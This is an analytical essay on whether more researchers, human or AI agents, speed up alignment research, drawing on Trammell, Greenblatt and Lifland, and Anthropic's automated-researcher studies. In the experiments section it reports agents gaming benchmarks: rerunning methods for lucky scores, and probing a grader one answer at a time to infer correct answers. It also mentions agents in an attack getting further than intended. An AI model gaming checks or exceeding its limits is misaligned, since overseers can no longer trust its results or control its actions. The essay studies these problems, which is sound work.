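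The decision not to release the model also shows that OpenAI's tests can catch a problem before launch and that the company will sometimes act on the result. But a regression in a leading developer's newest model means nobody can rely on each version being better aligned than the last. OpenAI still has to find the cause of the regression.

Harm can also increase while the rate of misbehaviour falls. Suppose an AI system goes wrong in 0.1% of its steps and takes ten steps per task. About 1% of its tasks go wrong. If its successor goes wrong half as often per step but takes a thousand steps per task, about 39% of its tasks go wrong. The system cards mostly describe rates in fixed tests, while the incidents reflect how much agents now do and how hard companies look for problems. OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past behaviour in September and warned that it might find more incidents.

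This evidence doesn't form a time series, because developers define deception differently and often change their tests when they release a model. The fairest reading is that models in ordinary conversation are more honest and helpful than they were in 2020, but that alignment methods do not yet keep highly autonomous agents within limits. In a report quoted by Engadget, OpenAI said it didn't believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

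### Would today's methods work on far more capable AI?

Here there are only judgements to go on. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* collected several of them in early 2026, before the summer's incidents.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks models now understand human values fairly well simply because they learn from so much human writing. He also expects people to get many chances to fail at alignment and learn from it. He thinks new models are too expensive and improve too gradually for any one of them to suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

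David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He assumed no further progress on alignment. Current models were more aligned than he had expected, and he was optimistic about using weaker but trusted models to supervise stronger ones.

Leike is more cautious, although he agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step. He says the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode", because its models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, also expects the crucial difficulty to be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says basic methods of supervising models with other models have worked better than he expected, but that much of this would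 break down with AI far beyond human ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says one reason is that a system more capable than people has far more possible actions, including new ways of hiding what it does.

The disagreement depends largely on whether failures will stay recoverable. If Garriga-Alonso is right, researchers can keep learning from real mistakes and don't need a finished theory by any particular date. If a misaligned system could at some point prevent correction, researchers would need enough understanding before then. The Hugging Face attack supports each side a little. People detected and stopped it, as Garriga-Alonso would expect, but the agents got much further than their developers intended.

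The optimists' reasons are also weaker evidence for the value of hiring than they first seem. Garriga-Alonso is optimistic mainly because he thinks models picked up human values from the text that developers used to make them more capable. If so, the problem turned out to be easier than people feared, and models would probably have picked up those values with half as many alignment researchers. The field can take more credit for model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can test remedies on them, and for methods of supervising models with other models.

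Greenblatt has argued that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and thinks it could fall to 7% with enough political will. That scenario includes international coordination as well as much more spending on safety, so the 7% figure doesn't estimate what extra researchers alone would achieve. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer.

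### What else changed besides the number of researchers?

Even if the field agreed on how to measure progress, progress per researcher would be misleading because the conditions of the work have changed so much.

Researchers today have much more computing power than in 2020, and far more capable models to study, which makes effects such as emergent misalignment easier to find. AI tools also now write much of the code for experiments. These changes would have sped up the field even if it had hired nobody. But the problems have also changed, so the field can solve many of its old ones and be no closer to finishing. In the conference dataset, the largest subject up to 2022 was adversarial robustness, which is about models that misbehave when someone tampers with their inputs. There were very few papers then on scheming or on monitoring models.

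Most of the growth is also too recent to judge. If organisations had always been their present size, McAleese's list would add up to about 2,500 researcher-years between 2020 and 2025, two-thirds of them in the last three years. Accounting for growth within organisations would make that share larger. Anyone who joined in 2023 and needs five years to become a research lead won't be one until 2028.

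Soares's imaginary project needs 900 researcher-years of divisible work and four lines of thought that take 25 years each. He supposed that only a twentieth of the effort on the divisible work would count, so 2,500 researcher-years of effort would complete 125, or 14% of it. If somebody had started on all four lines of thought in 2020, they would be 24% complete after six years. So even in an example designed to show that serial time is the bottleneck, a field of this size would be further behind on the work that more people could speed up. Because the project's numbers are invented, this shows only that slow progress so far doesn't establish a shortage of serial time.

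### Can the record separate serial limits from low-quality growth?

If theoretical understanding has progressed slowly since 2020 despite all the hiring, one explanation is that it depends on steps nobody can hurry. Another is that newcomers are less able than earlier researchers, or choose easier problems. In the first case, the field should mainly start early and try to gain more time. In the second, it should hire and train differently.

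The effect of growth on the field's output depends on who joins. Under Lotka's law, a rule of thumb, the number of people who publish X items is inversely proportional to a power of X. In a count of posts over six months in 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, about 80 people had written one post and the exponent was about 2.3. That implies roughly 16 people with two posts and 6 with three. If newcomers are like the existing members, doubling the field doubles the number of people at every level of output, including the highest.

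The other is Price's law, named after the historian who imagined the apple orchard. Under this law, half of a field's contributions come from the square root of its membership. The productive core would then be about 17 people in a field of 300 and about 24 in a field of 600, so doubling the field would add only seven. Both rules count publications without measuring the importance of their ideas. Which rule fits alignment depends on whether newcomers resemble the people already there, which neither rule can settle.

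The more serious obstacle is that the growth hardly reached the work that is supposed to be serial. In McAleese's list, 12 people worked on agent foundations in 2020, 10 at MIRI and 2 at a group called CORAL. By 2025 MIRI had stopped doing technical research, and the three small groups that remained had 8 people in total, a third fewer than in 2020, while the whole field had grown at least fourfold. Another 4 people worked on theory at ARC. The conference dataset has a similar imbalance, with 657 papers on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations, although theorists probably publish more of their work elsewhere.

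Nobody has tested whether adding people speeds up conceptual research on alignment. If theory has stalled, the simplest explanation may be that there are very few theorists. The record also can't refute Soares, because he never denied that more experimenters would produce more experiments.

The UK AI Security Institute's grants could provide a better test, since many of them fund work on theoretical questions. In a few years, somebody could compare progress on the questions it funded with progress on those it shortlisted but turned down. A fair comparison would use only proposals close to the cut-off on either side, because the institute presumably funded the ones it thought most likely to succeed. If there has been much more progress on the funded questions, the field was short of people or money. If there has been little progress on either group, the likelier obstacle is a missing idea,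 or a problem that the institute stated badly.

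## What happens when the added researchers are AI agents?

The field can also grow by adding automated researchers, which are AI agents that run research tasks. Nobody has to recruit them, and a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. A new copy can start with everything an existing one has recorded about the project, which removes most of the training time behind Brooks's law. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic's busiest internal platform had about 30,000 agents working simultaneously on research and engineering tasks in August 2026. McAleese counted 604 people in the whole technical safety field in 2025.

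Thirty thousand agents don't do the work of 30,000 people, and most of them aren't working on safety. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 12% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI-driven research. If the agents were divided the same way, about 3,600 were working on safety. Even so, copying agents could soon give alignment far more researchers than anyone could hire, so it matters how progress changes with the number of copies.

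### Is there a limit to how many copies help?

The equations economists usually use have no such limit, because they keep the duplication parameter constant however large the field grows. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

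He therefore adds a second quantity to the model:

useful research effort = the smaller of R and P

R is the total research input, including agents. P is the most research effort that anyone can currently divide up, coordinate and combine. It depends on what Trammell calls "parallelization technology". His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project make good use of more computing power.

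Suppose a company has 1,000 agents and could make good use of 8,000. It doubles its number of agents every six months, but the number it can use doubles only once a year. After three years, both numbers are 64,000. After five years, the company has about a million agents and can use only a quarter of them. From the third year on, useful effort doubles once a year, no matter how many more agents the company runs.

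Trammell mainly asks whether AI that improves AI would set off an explosion, in which progress keeps getting faster. If the quality of AI algorithms has grown faster than the research input behind it, the standard model predicts an explosion once AI does all the research. In his model, the outcome also depends on how fast P rises.

| How fast the usable amount of research (P) rises | What happens once AI does the research |
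|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research input | An explosion, as in the standard model |
| More slowly than research input, but faster than technology in general | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no lasting acceleration |

P is finite for two reasons. First, some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any of them faster. Second, the agents have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell expects agents to be much easier to coordinate than people, which could produce a large one-time jump in P. After that, raising P further is a research problem.

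Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers has usually been a tighter limit than P. If so, past estimates of the duplication parameter can't show where the ceiling is, and he says the ceiling has barely been studied. His model covers AI development in general and has no separate ceiling for alignment. If alignment's ceiling is lower, for example because fewer of its results are easy to test, automation would speed up building dangerous AI more than making it safe.

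### Are faster copies different from more copies?

An agent can also think faster than a person. This shortens the thinking in every step of a chain, whereas more copies only add parallel labour. The experiments still take as long as before.

Take one of Soares's 25-year pieces of work, and suppose that some share of the 25 years goes on waiting for experiments.

| Share spent on experiments | 50 copies at human speed | One agent thinking 50 times as fast |
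|---|---|---|
| None | 25 years | 6 months |
| 10% | 25 years | 3 years |
| 30% | 25 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 25 years | 13 years |

Speed is therefore a more serious challenge to Soares's argument than numbers are. If the long pieces of alignment research consist almost entirely of thought, a fast enough agent could finish one within a year. But the agent has to be able to do that kind of thinking, and speed won't help if it can't find the missing concept.

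Checking by people also happens at human speed. If a 25-year piece of research has 100 steps and someone needs a week to check each one, checking alone takes almost two years. Companies can avoid this delay by checking less. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's offline monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts each week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious reach a person. That may be reasonable for catching misbehaviour, but someone still has to judge whether a new theory of alignment is right.

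Some research steps depend on events outside the laboratory. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic accepts that even an AI able to design its own successors couldn't learn what a drug does over decades of use. Similarly, thinking faster doesn't help if the only way to learn how an alignment method behaves over a year of deployment is to deploy it for a year.

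### What do the three imaginary companies show?

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the combined effect of more, faster and better researchers. They describe three companies that have the same total computing power but use it over different lengths of time.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
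| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | The median at today's leading companies | A mixture, including some of the best | All near the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a real company with one calendar year and 200,000 agents, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week of work. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in size, so he expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp only slightly faster has to explain why the two steps differ.

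This argument depends mostly on speed. To allow for duplicated work, Greenblatt and Lifland gave SlowCorp only five times fewer people than NormalCorp, but gave AutomatedCorp 50 times more. They note that this implies an exponent on headcount of about 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger, so each step changes output by a factor of about three. If the effects multiply, extra copies would account for roughly a factor of three in a 20-fold speed-up, and speed and ability for a factor of six. Nobody has measured the 0.3 exponent. If it were 0.1, the extra copies would make research only 1.5 times as fast, and if it were 0.7, 15 times as fast.

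Several of their other assumptions bear on serial depth:

- **Experiments.** Taken literally, AutomatedCorp could spend five years training one model on 50,000 chips. The real company could do this only if 2.5 million chips could finish the same training in five weeks. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore any such advantage, so readers have to judge for themselves how much slow experiments would hold the company back. An experiment that takes a month would feel like four years to its agents.
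- **Variety.** They assume that somebody has already found a way to stop the agents from all having the same ideas. Trammell thinks that copies of today's models are much less varied than a human team of the same size. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.
- **Short deadlines.** People lose time starting projects and switching between them, so a week may be worth much less than a fiftieth of a year. SlowCorp would then do badly for a reason that doesn't make 50 years especially productive.
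- **Balance.** A farm with a hundredth of its water loses most of its wheat, but a hundred times more water wouldn't help much. In the same way, companies may already have about as many researchers as their chips can support.

Greenblatt answers the last objection by noting that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without reaching an obvious point of balance. He also argues that aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do could make the same objection about becoming as fast as us, and they would be wrong. But companies had more than a decade to adapt to more chips, and their methods might not suit a sudden change in the number and speed of researchers.

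### How did agents do on problems with a score?

In two experiments at Anthropic, teams of AI agents worked on alignment problems. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

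Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared their findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. The best method transferred partly to new subjects, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark notes in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the coding score was still double the human result. When the team tried another of the agents' better methods on a commercial Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

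This shows that the steps that had to happen in order took less than five days, at least for this form of the problem. Each training run took under two hours, so an agent working for the average of 89 hours had time for more than 40 runs in a row. If each run took two months, as it might with a very large model, 40 in a row would take almost seven years. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but the study tested only teams of nine.

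In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten kinds of failure, such as deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, training small models for about 30 minutes at a time. The agents could see their scores on several benchmarks, but the researchers kept one benchmark hidden for a final check. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

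For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. These conditions favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts.

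Picking the best of many attempts also makes progress look faster than it is. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 worthless methods will look about eight points better than doing nothing, and the best of 10,000 about twelve points better. Running more copies therefore requires a stricter test. Agents sometimes exploited this randomness. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those the agent had rerun the same method to get a lucky score.

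Wen's agents found more surprising loopholes. One trick was to change a single answer at a time and work out the correct answers from whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks. Anthropic reports in a separate summary that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

### Do copies need different starting points?

When Wen's team gave each of the nine agents its own broad direction, the group improved faster and finished with a higher score. Without the directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own answers, so their work amounted to fewer than nine independent attempts.

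Chen's team found no such benefit from giving five agents different human ideas to start from, or from starting single runs with a human idea. The two findings may not conflict, because Wen's directions were vague, while Chen's were specific proposals that the agents had to carry out faithfully before moving on. Wen's team also found in development tests that agents did much worse when they started with a list of specific ideas.

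Chen's agents also converged. On the flattery problem, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which is the dominant approach in published work. They still made steady progress, so variety may not matter much when the standard approach works and only needs improving. Variety should matter more when the standard approach is wrong, as the arithmetic of shared flaws implies.

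Copies may also gain from building on one another. When the five agents working on flattery couldn't read each other's results, they closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%. Chen's team ran each version only once, but if the difference holds up, some of the improvements depended on earlier ones.

Agents can make many successive attempts quickly when each one is short. About 150 attempts shared among five agents is 30 each, or one every hour and a half. Chen's team warns that more serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. If each attempt took a week, 30 successive attempts would take seven months, and adding a thousand agents would shorten that only if it reduced the number of rounds needed.

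### How did agents do on open-ended questions?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes alignment research that people can check fairly easily, through experiments or formal proofs, from conceptual research that neither method can test well. Wen's and Chen's experiments are both of the first kind. Automating such work could still help conceptual research by freeing people's time. Wen's team argues that well-specified problems take researchers' time away from vaguer and riskier ones.

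*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that is harder to check. It used the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data a model receives has changed. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model and its helpers, and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

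They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help, and many of their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

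Both agents finished with more than half of their budget unspent, so they had enough effort available, in the sense of Trammell's R, but lacked the judgement to use it. A thousand copies might have explored more ideas, but most of that exploration would be wasted if each copy gave up too early. Kirgis's team also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, with different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures, which suggests the weakness was common to the leading models of the time.

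The study provides little evidence about serial depth. The original authors had spent months on their questions and the agents had six days, but the agents didn't use all of that time. The sample was only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the questions their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. The result also doesn't show how a hundred agents would perform under someone with good judgement. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

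The automated reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human ones, but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. If such reviewers were reliable, developers could use them to train better researchers, and some hard-to-check work would become easier to check. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewers recognise good research or reject everything. Chen's team cites the worry that an automated researcher is more dangerous on work humans find hard to supervise, because the people checking it may miss its errors.

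### Has Anthropic's research sped up?

Anthropic runs 30,000 agents, so it should be a good place to look for an effect. The company rates how far AI has taken over each part of its research and development. It says Claude "led" work when Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

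The effect on pace was smaller than one might expect from those numbers. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

This doesn't give a value for the duplication parameter, because nobody knows how much work an agent does. Suppose the company had 3,000 human researchers. If each of the 30,000 agents did as much work as a person, the workforce would be 11 times as large, and a speed-up of less than two would put the parameter below 0.3. If each agent did a tenth as much, the workforce would have doubled, and the same speed-up would fit a parameter only slightly below 1.

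Amdahl's law suggests another explanation. If agents did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast. A speed-up below two could therefore mean that people still do more than half of the work that sets the pace, such as choosing problems and checking results. In that case, adding agents wouldn't help, but giving them more of that work would, if they could do it well.

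The estimate of pace is also uncertain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined an earlier Anthropic report, points out that well-calibrated answers to staff surveys of this kind are hard to get, and that the company's argument overlooked that research could speed up greatly before AI can do all of it.

### How could somebody measure the effect of more copies?

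None of these studies tested the same problem with different numbers of agents. Trammell proposes doing this with a well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, as efficiently as possible. Researchers would give the problem to larger and larger groups of agents for the same fixed period and find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. They could then test how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The fixed period matters because a long project also slows down as the easy improvements run out, which could be mistaken for the effect of having too many agents.

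The same design would suit weak-to-strong supervision, which is an alignment problem. Wen's agents cost about $2,000 each for five days, so groups of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 agents would cost about $240,000 in total. Running each size three times would help separate real differences from luck and would cost a little over $700,000.

A variation could measure serial depth by holding the total hours constant. If 90 agents working for nine hours did as well as nine agents working for 90 hours, the steps that must happen in order would take less than nine hours. If the 90 agents did much worse, either those steps take longer or the agents can't coordinate well enough. Giving the agents better tools for sharing results would help show which.

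The same experiment on an open-ended question would need human judges. Kirgis's team could study only two papers because experts took days to review each one. Comparing five group sizes on ten questions, with three runs of each, would produce 150 papers. At three days per review, one expert would need 450 working days, or nearly two years. Several experts could share the reviews, but reviewers must know a question well to judge answers to it, and the same reviewers must read all 15 papers on that question for the comparison to be fair.
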